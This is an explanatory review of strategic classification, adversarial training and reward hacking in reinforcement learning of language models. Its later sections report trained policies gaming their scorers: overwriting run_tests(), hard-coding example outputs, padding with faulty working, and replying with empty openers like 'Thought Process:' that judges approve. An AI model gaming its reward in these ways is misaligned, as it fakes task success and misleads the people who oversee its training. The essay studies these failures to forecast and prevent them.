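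The attacker who alters a digit wants the classifier to be wrong. An applicant for a loan doesn't care whether the bank is wrong, only whether it lends to her. In *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020), both are cases of one model. Each agent has features x, a correct label of +1 or −1, and a number r for how much she values the label +1. She picks the new features z that maximize

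$$r \cdot \mathbb{1}[h(z) = 1] - c(z; x),$$

where $h$ is the classifier and the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if $h$ gives her the label +1 and for 0 otherwise. If r is 0 for everyone, nobody moves, and the problem is ordinary classification. If r is 1 for everyone, it is the game that Hardt and colleagues studied. The adversary appears when r can be 1 or −1 and each agent wants the opposite of her correct label.

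At a bank, that last case would include reliable borrowers who spend money to be refused a loan. Such people are rare, but wanting to avoid a label can make sense. Sundaram and colleagues mention Covid-19 testing early in the pandemic, when some people without paid leave avoided tests because they feared losing income.

An adversary can be easier to handle computationally than agents with arbitrary preferences, even if it is harder in other respects. Sundaram and colleagues show that when a given change is equally hard for every agent, a designer can find the best linear classifier in reasonable time if every agent wants the wrong label, but the problem is NP-hard if preferences are arbitrary.

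Strategic movement can also make learning require far more data. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, and classes with a higher VC dimension generally need more examples. Sundaram and colleagues find that, for linear classifiers, the VC dimension under strategic movement is at most one more than the number of features, provided again that a given change costs everyone the same. Without that condition, it can be infinite with just two features. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a class whose VC dimension rises from 1 to infinity once agents can move any distance, however short.

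Vorobeychik goes further than Sundaram and colleagues and calls nearly all common versions of strategic classification mathematically identical to adversarial machine learning. He says the fields differ mainly in their usual cost functions, which researchers chose more for convenience than from evidence about real attackers. He answers the objection that strategic agents don't try to maximize error by arguing that maximizing error was only a stand-in for what attackers want, and that the standard defense works with any model of how attackers behave.

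He is right about the form of the problem. But in the example with 10,000 inputs, the choice of cost function determines whether an attack is trivial or something nobody would attempt. His view also fits attacks on reward models better than attacks on image classifiers. Someone who attacks a reward model wants a higher score, as a loan applicant does, and differs from the best-responding agent mainly in what each change costs.

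### Training against plausible attackers

A designer who knows something about an attacker's aims can prepare for fewer attacks than one who assumes the attacker gains from any error. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) built a training method on this idea in *Adversaries with Incentives*. They describe an attacker by a table that lists, for each correct label, which wrong labels would benefit him. Someone who wants to disrupt traffic might gain by making a stop sign look like a yield sign but gain nothing by confusing two parking signs.

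The designer chooses a set $U$ of such tables that seem plausible and trains the classifier $f$ to minimize

$$\max_{u \in U}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(y, f(x + \delta_u)\big)\big],$$

where $\ell$ counts errors and $\delta_u$ is the change that an attacker with table $u$ would make to picture $x$. If $U$ holds every possible table, this is ordinary adversarial training, because the worst attacker is the one who gains from every error. If $U$ holds only the attacker who gains from nothing, it is training with no attacks at all. In between, the algorithm uses gradient steps to push each picture toward a label the attacker wants, then adjusts the classifier to label the altered picture correctly, and repeats.

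Ehrenberg and colleagues first measured how much accuracy is lost to excessive caution. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, a ResNet18 network labeled 93.1% of unaltered pictures correctly after ordinary training and 79.8% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network got 45.5% right under attack from an adversary, and averaged 69.9% against attackers who wanted only one particular wrong label for each kind of picture. Training against the one such attacker that the network would actually face raised accuracy under attack by at least another 6 points on average, and by up to 10 for the easier attackers.

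A designer will seldom know that much, so the experiments also included sets defined by a single loose assumption. One set contained attackers who wanted errors within a category, such as a dog labeled as a cat, and the other contained those who wanted errors across categories, such as a dog labeled as a truck. For GTSRB, a collection of road sign images, the categories were types of sign. The table gives ResNet18's accuracy in percent.

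| Pictures and errors wanted | Training | No attack | Worst attacker in the set | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, within category | strategic | 78.9 | 52.5 | 40.7 |
| | adversarial | 79.8 | 49.6 | 45.5 |
| CIFAR-10, across categories | strategic | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| | adversarial | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |
| Road signs, within category | strategic | 92.0 | 64.9 | 61.7 |
| | adversarial | 90.9 | 55.4 | 53.9 |
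| Road signs, across categories | strategic | 92.0 | 79.1 | 49.0 |
| | adversarial | 90.9 | 73.0 | 53.9 |

Strategic training did better in all four cases against the attackers it had prepared for, by between 2.9 and 9.5 points. The gain on CIFAR-10 was smallest for errors within a category, which is unsurprising because adversaries mostly cause errors of that kind anyway. The last column shows the effect of a wrong assumption. A designer who prepared for attacks that make the model mistake dogs for trucks, and then faced the full adversary, would have 33.4% accuracy instead of 45.5%. Surprisingly, on road signs, training against errors within a category also protected better against the full adversary than adversarial training did.

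Ehrenberg and colleagues' attackers have preferences but, like the adversary, face no penalty for changing a picture by any amount up to a fixed distance. This keeps the preferences from the best-response model and drops the penalty for changing the input. Preferences are the less important of the two for a reward model, where everyone wants the same thing.

### Attacks that have to pay for themselves

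Kireev and colleagues model an attacker who pays a separate cost to change each feature and gains money if the attack succeeds. The total cost is the sum of these costs. They distinguish an attacker with a fixed budget from one who attacks only when the gain exceeds the cost by some margin.

Their search tries every permitted change to a single feature, without using gradients, and makes the one that raises the chance of success most per dollar. For example, it prefers a change that adds 0.2 to that chance for $2 over one that adds 0.3 for $10. It then repeats this from the new set of features. Against a neural network for tabular data, the method succeeded more often and at lower cost than a version of PGD that the researchers had adapted to such data. Its attacks on that network cost on average 3% more than the cheapest possible ones. Across all the models they tested, the average excess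 was 80% but the median was zero, because a few attacks cost more than a hundred times the minimum.

The researchers tested the search on a detector of automated Twitter accounts, where a cheat can buy older accounts, likes and retweets. With unlimited money, the search fooled the detector in 87.0% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. When each attack had to at least break even, the success rate fell to 21.6%, so a forecast that ignored costs would have overstated the number of profitable attacks fourfold. On a set of card payments, where the attacker could change the type of card, the email domain and the device, the break-even requirement lowered the success rate much less, from 68.2% to 56.2%. The researchers estimated the prices and gains themselves, and no real fraudsters took part, so the Twitter result could change considerably if old accounts were cheaper than assumed.

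Assumptions about attackers' budgets and profits also affect the defense. On a set of home-loan applications, training against attackers with a fixed budget did little to stop attackers who cared about profit, and at one setting it even increased their profit. Training against profit-seekers worked better. Even a model trained only against attackers seeking a profit of at least a million cut the attack success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy. Removing every feature an attacker could change would stop these attacks entirely, but it lowered accuracy on the home loans from 68.0% to 55.6%, where guessing gets about 50%. For the Twitter detector, it lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%.

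### Best responses to a neural network

A best-responding agent can't use the attacker's gradient search directly, because an accept-or-reject decision gives her no gradient to follow. The decision is −1 on one side of the boundary and +1 on the other, so a small step almost never changes it. The common workaround is to replace the decision with the continuous score $h$ behind it and maximize $h(z) - c(x, z)$. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2025) shows that this gives wrong answers even for a linear classifier.

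Suppose applicants have one feature z, the score is h(z) = z, anyone scoring above 0 is accepted, and moving costs half the squared distance. Changing the decision from −1 (reject) to +1 (accept) is worth 2, so an applicant should be willing to move up to 2 units. An applicant who maximizes score minus cost, however, moves exactly 1 unit from any starting point. One who starts at −0.5 moves to 0.5 at a cost of 0.5, although reaching the boundary would have cost only 0.125. One who starts at −1.5 moves to −0.5 at the same cost and is still rejected, although a cost of 1.125 would have been enough for acceptance.

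Tripling the score, so that h(z) = 3z, doesn't change which people the classifier accepts, but the calculated move becomes 3 units for everyone, at a cost of 4.5, more than twice what acceptance is worth. Geary and colleagues found both kinds of error in a test with two features, where some points moved too far past the boundary and others stayed put when moving would have been worth the cost. They note that the gradient method sometimes incurs a higher cost than is rational.

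Their remedy is to look for the cheapest change that gets the agent accepted, on condition that it costs less than 2. They turn the two conditions into terms with adjustable weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = c(x, z) - \lambda\,\big(h(z) - \gamma\big) + \mu\,\big(c(x, z) - 2\big),$$

where γ is a small safety margin. This is a Lagrangian, a standard device for optimizing under constraints. The algorithm moves z to lower the total and adjusts λ and μ, which can't go below zero, to raise it. While the classifier still rejects z, λ grows and pulls z toward acceptance. Once z is past the boundary, λ shrinks and the cost draws z back toward the cheapest accepted point. If the cost goes above 2, μ grows and pulls z back toward where the agent started. For a linear classifier in their test, this reproduced the exact best response. For a neural network it finds a local optimum, which may not be the best one.

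After either search, they check whether the classifier accepts the result and whether reaching it cost less than 2. If either check fails, the agent stays where she was. A perfect best response would also achieve every success that passes these checks, so the number of successes is a lower bound on the true number, which is unknown. The search that finds more successes is therefore closer to the true number.

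In *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) found that, by that test, the gradient method often misses most of the gaming. They trained small neural networks on nine datasets. On a dataset about bank customers, the gradient method found a profitable change for 0.4% of the points and the Lagrangian method for 12.8%. On the loan dataset Give Me Some Credit, the figures were 5.0% and 20.9%. The gradient method did better on only one of the nine, with 17.3% against 15.6%. The gap was much smaller in their 2025 experiments on the same loan data, where the two methods found profitable changes for 60.8% and 61.2% of the points with an ordinary neural network.

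An analyst who forecasts gaming this way can therefore underestimate it if the search is poor, even with the costs and the agents' motives exactly right. The Lagrangian counts are also lower bounds.

The 2026 paper also uses the method to train classifiers. Its algorithm accounts for how agents' responses shift as the classifier changes, whereas an earlier approach treated the responses as fixed at each step. Geary and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, but this overstates the results. Their algorithm had the highest accuracy under gaming on six of the nine datasets, sometimes by less than the margin of error, and tied for first on another. On the mobile phone dataset, it reached only 64.5%, compared with 86.0% for the simpler approach with the Lagrangian responses. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units each and took tables of features as input, and neither paper tested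 the method on text.

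## How does a policy in training come upon an exploit?

Because a policy in training learns only from the responses it samples, an exploit must first turn up by chance.

### One update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek later used at larger scale for its R1 reasoning model. Each GRPO update has four steps.

1. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt.
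2. The scorer gives each response a score.
3. The algorithm converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, using the mean and standard deviation of the group.
4. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that responses with positive advantages become more likely and responses with negative ones less likely.

If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The response that scored 3 is neither reinforced nor discouraged, because its score equals the group mean. If all four had the same score, the policy would learn nothing from them. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of the signal depends on the size of the group and the variety of its scores. Lambert observes that GRPO often uses far more responses per prompt than other methods.

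*FIPO* (2026) notes, in comparing GRPO with older methods, that GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, whatever it contributed. An update therefore reinforces all of a high-scoring response, including the parts that did nothing to fool the scorer. Those useless parts become less common only because they also appear in responses that score badly.

Suppose a group has fifteen honest responses with equal scores and one exploit that scores higher. The exploit's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, and each honest response's advantage is about −0.26. These values are the same whether the exploit scores 0.1 more or 100 more, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the lead. No advantage in a group of sixteen can exceed √15, so an exploit that scores only slightly higher than honest responses can get the maximum. If the honest scores differ, a larger lead does increase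 the exploit's advantage, but not beyond that limit.

That push also makes the exploit more likely to turn up again. If each response has a 0.1% chance of being the exploit, about 1.6% of groups of sixteen contain one. The share rises to 15% at a 1% chance and 56% at a 5% chance. The exploit's frequency grows slowly while it is rare and can then grow very fast.

GRPO limits this in two ways. First, it stops rewarding further changes to a token's probability once that probability has moved a set fraction from its value when the policy sampled the token. This limits a single update, and later updates can move the probability further. Second, a KL penalty applies to the policy's total distance from the reference policy.

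### The penalty as a manipulation cost

For a single prompt, the penalized objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y) R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where the second sum is the KL divergence from the reference policy and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't help, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every response:

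$$R(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta = \text{constant}.$$

Solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is concave, so this is its only maximum. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

The penalty lowers a response's reward by β log(π/π_ref) when the response becomes more likely than it was under the reference policy. Each doubling of the response's probability adds 0.69β to the penalty. A policy that always gave a response with reference probability p would have a penalty of β log(1/p), which is larger for responses that were rarer under the reference policy.

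Suppose an exploit has a reference probability of one in a million and scores 5 points higher than the alternatives, which all score the same. Using it every time would incur a KL penalty of β log(1,000,000), or 13.8β.

| KL weight β | Cost of always using the exploit | Exploit's probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 0.015% |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 2.2% |
| 0.36 | 5.0 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 94.5% |
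| 0.2 | 2.8 | over 99.99% |

A best-responding agent that had to use the exploit either always or never would adopt it once its cost fell below the gain of 5, which happens at a β of about 0.36. The policy can mix the two, so its optimum changes more smoothly, but only slightly. Cutting β from 0.5 to 0.3 still takes the exploit from rare to nearly all of the policy's outputs.

Unlike an applicant's cost, this penalty depends on how unlikely the reference policy was to give a response, not on the effort of producing it. A page of confident padding may incur almost no penalty if the reference policy already tends to pad, while a single odd word can incur a large one. When engineers switch the penalty off, the optimal policy gives only the highest-scoring responses, however rare they were at the start.

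### Waiting for the first sample

The optimum is where training would end if it could account for every possible response, but an actual run learns only from the responses it samples. If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each rollout, a run with 512 rollouts per step first samples it after 1,953 steps on average. There is a 5% chance that it appears in the first 100 steps and a 36% chance that it still hasn't appeared after 2,000.

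These figures don't depend on β or on how far the exploit outscores other responses, and the optimum doesn't depend on the number of rollouts. An analyst who computed the optimum for a β of 0.3 would predict almost total gaming, but a 300-step run would have an 86% chance of ending without a single instance.

The waiting time assumes that the exploit's probability stays put until the policy finds it, which is often wrong. If the exploit is an extreme form of something that already scores well, such as padding, updates on milder forms will make it likelier long before it first appears. If it has nothing in common with the responses that score well, those updates may make it rarer still. (Someone who wants to find exploits sooner can train an attack policy for the purpose.)

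### How quality rises and falls

The best-known measurements of this process, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used GPT-3 models and are now several years old. Gao and colleagues used a gold scorer with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized responses to get higher scores from the smaller models, using the gold scorer as the measure of true quality.

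They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n selection, which samples n responses from the unchanged starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured the distance from the starting policy as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these curves fitted the change in quality:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

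The values of a and b depend on the method and the reward model, and b falls as the reward model gets larger. On both curves, quality rises to a peak and then falls. It returns to its starting level at twice the peak's distance for best-of-n and at 2.7 times the peak's distance for reinforcement learning, which correspond to 4 and 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has less evidence to support it. It can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, but a curve quadratic in d fit those methods about as well.

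Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve quality and to damage it. Best-of-n can only pick from responses the starting policy writes, so even with 60,000 samples it has a 6% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million exploit. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the last step produced, so responses that were once too rare to sample can become common enough to sample. But much of the policy's movement away from its starting point is unrelated to the score. When Gao and colleagues plotted quality against the reward model's score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

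For a given distance from the starting policy, the KL penalty raised the policy's score but not its quality, which widened the gap between them. Its effect on quality was similar to that of stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't steer it toward real improvement.

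A larger policy didn't game more, either. Quality peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between score and quality was nearly identical. That comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought neither policy was capable of deliberately manipulating a scorer, so it would be unwise to extend the result to current models.

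They also found no equally clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best attainable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. By this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by 2.3, and going further risks gaming.

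In Aouad and colleagues' experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this particular form. They used best-of-n and approximated the penalized optimum by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt, rather than training any policies. A pool of that size has less than a 1% chance of containing an exploit that occurs once in a million responses, so the experiments can't show what a long training run would find.

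### Fresh labels

When a policy's responses drift off-distribution for the reward model, one remedy is to pause training, collect new judgments of what the policy currently writes, and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k, and both the coefficients and the additivity of distance hold up, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d \log k.$$

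The extra term grows ever more slowly. A second round adds 0.69bd, a third 0.41bd and a fourth 0.29bd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer. Gaming shrank from round to round as the reward models improved. In most variants the gains tapered off after three rounds, and in all of them some gaming remained after the fourth. This loosely agrees with the predicted slowdown, but it doesn't test the formula because the rounds didn't divide up one fixed distance.

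Pooling the judgments from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was reliable, while policies that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from early gaming. Wolf and colleagues suggest that such a policy may have lost so much variety that later rounds can do little to correct it.

New labels can correct only exploits that the policy has begun to produce. Each round in this experiment collected two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, so an exploit that appears in one in a million responses has a 0.2% chance of being labeled in a given round.

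In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model at every training step without new labels, partly by giving it access to the policy's internal activations. This improved the policy's win rates on a standard test of chat responses. But the update treats the highest-scoring response in each group as the preferred one. If that response is an exploit, the update trains the reward model to score it even higher relative to the others.

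### When the penalty can't hold

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider whether a KL penalty can protect true quality. They treat the score as true quality plus an error. The answer depends on how often the reference policy produces responses with very large errors, and in particular on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of it exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

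Suppose a policy behaves like the reference policy, except that a share 5/t of its responses have errors above t. Its average score is then about 5 or more above the reference policy's, however large t is. The table gives the KL divergence this requires when errors are heavy-tailed, with the reference policy's chance of an error above t equal to $t^{-3}$, and when they are light-tailed, with that chance equal to $e^{-t}$.

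| Errors above t | Share of responses | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 | 4.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.072 | 4.97 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.0012 | 5.00 |

When the errors have a heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with almost no penalty by using rarer and more extreme errors. This is because the penalty for a response rises with the logarithm of its rarity, while the error grows faster. A high enough β could keep the one-in-a-million exploit rare, but no β is high enough here, because the sum Z in the formula for the optimum is infinite for every β.

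Kwa and colleagues prove that policies exist with an arbitrarily high average score, a KL divergence near zero and true quality no better than the reference policy's. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart. The proof does not show that training will find such a policy, and they think a run with a fixed penalty is more likely to end up far from the reference policy, where quality may also have improved.

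If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is light-tailed but has no upper limit, the optimum reaches any level of quality as β approaches zero. This result can fail if errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, errors average zero at every level of quality, but are large for middling responses and absent for very good and very bad ones. Selecting for extremely high scores then picks out middling responses whose errors happen to raise their scores.

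To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

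They also used the scorer's gradient to search for high-scoring token strings. The best string scored only modestly better than ordinary responses, and its probability under the Llama model was about $e^{-1340}$, so no training run would ever sample it. Using it for just 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

These measurements make catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for those two models, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary exploits. A sample of 16,000 responses has only a 1.6% chance of including a one-in-a-million response, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings. Light tails also didn't prevent the decline in quality that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on quality, and that features that increase the error may also make the response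 worse.

Capping the score removes heavy tails but does not prevent gaming. Tiwari and colleagues' policy gamed the Skywork model even though that model's scores never exceed 1.

### When hacking takes over

Neither the optimum nor the curves show when in a run an exploit will spread. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this in *SimHack*, using 325 training runs and over 19.3 million rollouts. The runs used 33 recipes, which differed in the model, prompt order, number of rollouts per prompt, learning rate and other settings. Each run trained a small Qwen3 model with GRPO to solve Python problems in an environment with one of two planted loopholes.

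In the "overwrite" environment, the prompt says that run_tests() will evaluate the solution but doesn't show that function. The policy can write its own version, which the environment then runs. In the "lazy" environment, a program passes if it gives the right outputs for the examples in the prompt, so the policy can hard-code them. In both environments, a program gets a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or the weaker check. Because the scorer is a fixed test procedure rather than a learned model, the runs are evidence about how exploits spread but not about how learned scorers go wrong.

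A successful hack and a correct solution earn the same reward, so the formula for the penalized optimum multiplies their initial probabilities by the same factor. If the starting policy solves a given problem ten times as often as it hacks it, the optimum keeps that ten-to-one ratio, whatever the KL weight. The optimum also doesn't depend on the order of the prompts or the number of rollouts, so on this reasoning the initial rates would determine how much the policy ends up hacking.

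Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. A policy that hacked more before training sometimes reached this point much later than one that hacked less. For the same starting policy, the onset also shifted considerably when they changed the prompt order, the number of rollouts or the learning rate, or just repeated the run.

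The formula treats each prompt separately, but a single network answers all of them. Learning to hack plausibly carries over between problems more easily than learning to solve them, because a fake run_tests() could work on any problem, while a correct solution works on only one. In the lazy environment, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first and blatant hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate.

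More rollouts per prompt could make hacking start earlier, as expected from the waiting-time arithmetic. Putting easy problems first also tended to make it start earlier. Deng and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the hard problems being grouped at the end, where there are few correct solutions to compete with the hacks.

The simulator SimHack tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else for each prompt, without modeling the network. At each step, it draws a batch of outcomes from these probabilities, computes each outcome's advantage as GRPO would, and adjusts the probabilities for all prompts. It estimates from real runs how strongly a hack on one prompt raises hacking on the others.

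In the main test, the simulator learned from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. For comparison, Deng and colleagues predicted each recipe's onset from five real runs of that recipe, then checked both predictions against other real runs.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
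| Loss in predicting early onsets | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The simulator could beat five real runs because five is a small sample of something that varies a lot, while the simulator produced 100 trajectories for each recipe. The 23.5% figure shows how unpredictable the onset is even after running the recipe five times.

The average makes both methods look slightly more accurate than they were, because it includes the recipe with the lowest learning rate, for which both had an error of exactly zero. Deng and colleagues set the onset to the final step whenever hacking never reached half, so hacking most likely never reached half in those runs. Without that recipe, the simulator still has the lower error, at 12.9% compared with 26.9%.

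The simulator has almost no advantage in predicting early onsets, the ones that matter for choosing a safe time to stop. The measure used here tests predictions of the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached their onset, and it penalizes late predictions more heavily than early ones. For the recipe with 32 rollouts per prompt, the simulator's loss was 0.144, compared with 0.038 for the five real runs.

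Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose among hand-designed prompt orders. In real training, the four they picked delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before that point. The loophole remained open, however. The simulations needed about 133 GPU-hours of small reference runs, while a single run of the larger model took about 49, so the method uses less compute than full runs once there are at least three recipes to compare.

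The forecasts cover new recipes, but only for the same pool of prompts and an environment that already has reference runs. The main test used only the overwrite loophole, and the models were far smaller than those that companies now deploy. The simulator also needs a definition of a hack in advance. In the overwrite environment, its starting estimates came from 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 problems, about a million in all, which a detector sorted into the three categories. If an exploit is absent from those rollouts or the detector misses it, the simulator can't forecast its spread.

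## Do gradient attacks find the exploits that trained policies find?

Developers could attack the scorer before training to find exploits that SimHack's reference runs might miss, and treat the results as a list of what the policy might do. This works only if attacks and trained policies find the same exploits.

### The same scorers, attacked and trained against

Tiwari and colleagues attacked three process reward models and then trained a policy against two of them, so the attacks can be compared directly with what training found. For each attack, they took eight flawed solutions to 2024 AIME problems and searched for one string of tokens that raised their average score. They then added that string to eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 exam.

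The position of the string depended on the scorer. With the Skywork models, the last step's score counts, so the string went at the end. With the Qwen model, the lowest step score counts, and text added after a mistake can't change the mistake's score, so the string went between the question and the solution.

| Scorer | No string | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
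| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 | above 0.8 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 | not tried |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 | 1.0 |

The last column shows the score a policy reached on the 2024 problems it trained on. The other figures are averages for the 2025 solutions.

Both the attack and the training run showed that the smaller Skywork model is easy to fool as a scorer, but they differed in how much they raised its scores and by what means. On 2025 problems, training raised the policy's average score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395, while the attack's 100 tokens added 0.619 to the scores of the solutions it was tested on. The attack's strings were mostly connectors, such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and formatting tokens, whereas the policy wrote elaborate but faulty working.

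To find out what the scorer was rewarding in that working, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model reword the policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. Scores fell from 0.641 to 0.472, but should have stayed the same if the gain had come from better reasoning. The researchers attribute this drop of 0.169, which is 43% of the total gain, to style. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered scores by only 0.02 on average, though that check used the larger Skywork model and so isn't an exact control.

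The remaining 57% of the gain isn't evidence of better reasoning, because a solution can keep its mathematical content when reworded and still be wrong. At least 96% of the policy's answers to the training problems were wrong, so nearly all of the gain was gaming when judged by correct answers. The 43% is only the share that depended on wording.

### A failed attack and a perfect score

The attack failed against the Qwen model. The best 100 tokens it found lowered the held-out average score from 0.287 to 0.245. But the policy trained against the same model got a perfect score without a single correct answer, by replying to every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A tester who relied on the attack might have wrongly concluded that this scorer was safe to train against.

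The attack could add text to a flawed solution but couldn't remove any. To improve the score of a solution with one bad step, it had to find words that raised the step's score despite the mistake. The policy could leave out all the steps and write a single harmless sentence, whose lowest step score is high because it contains no mistake.

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that taking the lowest step score protects the Qwen model, because a string that raises one step's score lowers others. This may well explain why the attack failed, but taking the lowest score offers no protection against a policy that writes only one step.

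The search may also have been poor. Filler that didn't change the scores would have kept the average for the eight 2024 solutions at 0.658, but the 100-token attack ended at 0.437. Either the search missed harmless strings, or almost any text in that position lowers the score. In both cases, the result doesn't put an upper limit on what a policy can score by writing something else.

A much simpler test gave a better warning. Deleting the question and leaving the solution unchanged lowered the Qwen model's scores by only 0.07 on average, so the scores can't have depended much on whether the solution answered the question.

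Eight solutions are a small sample. Without any added string, the Qwen model gave one set of eight flawed solutions an average of 0.658 and the other set 0.287, a larger difference than any that the attack produced. The policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, was also too weak to solve AIME problems more than rarely, so training had few correct answers to reinforce. A stronger policy might have raised its score partly by solving problems. The researchers did not train a policy against the larger Skywork model, so it is unclear whether that model would have resisted a trained policy as it resisted the attack.

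### An exploit that turned up by accident

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found almost the same empty sentence by accident while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on 30,000 questions. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the policy's responses. It received the question, the correct answer and the response, and output "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the response matched the correct answer.

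During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply. On 5,000 new questions, the trained policy wrote only "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases and only "Let's solve this problem step by step." in another 3%. The judge approved about 90% of its responses.

The run's KL penalty had a weight of only 0.01. At that weight, always giving a response that the starting policy gave once in a million times incurs a penalty of about 0.14, compared with a reward of 1 for the judge's approval. This comparison is rough because the run also rescaled its rewards. The openings were probably far more common than one in a million, since language models often begin answers this way, and the policy only had to learn to stop after the opening.

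Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses, including a colon and a blank space, on other judges, using five sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of responses each judge wrongly approved. The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the original run | 66.8 | 90.9 |
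| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

A policy trained against only one judge exposed a weakness in several others. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The researchers suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of with the response. The results partly support this. Removing the question from the judge's instructions cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's average error rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions.

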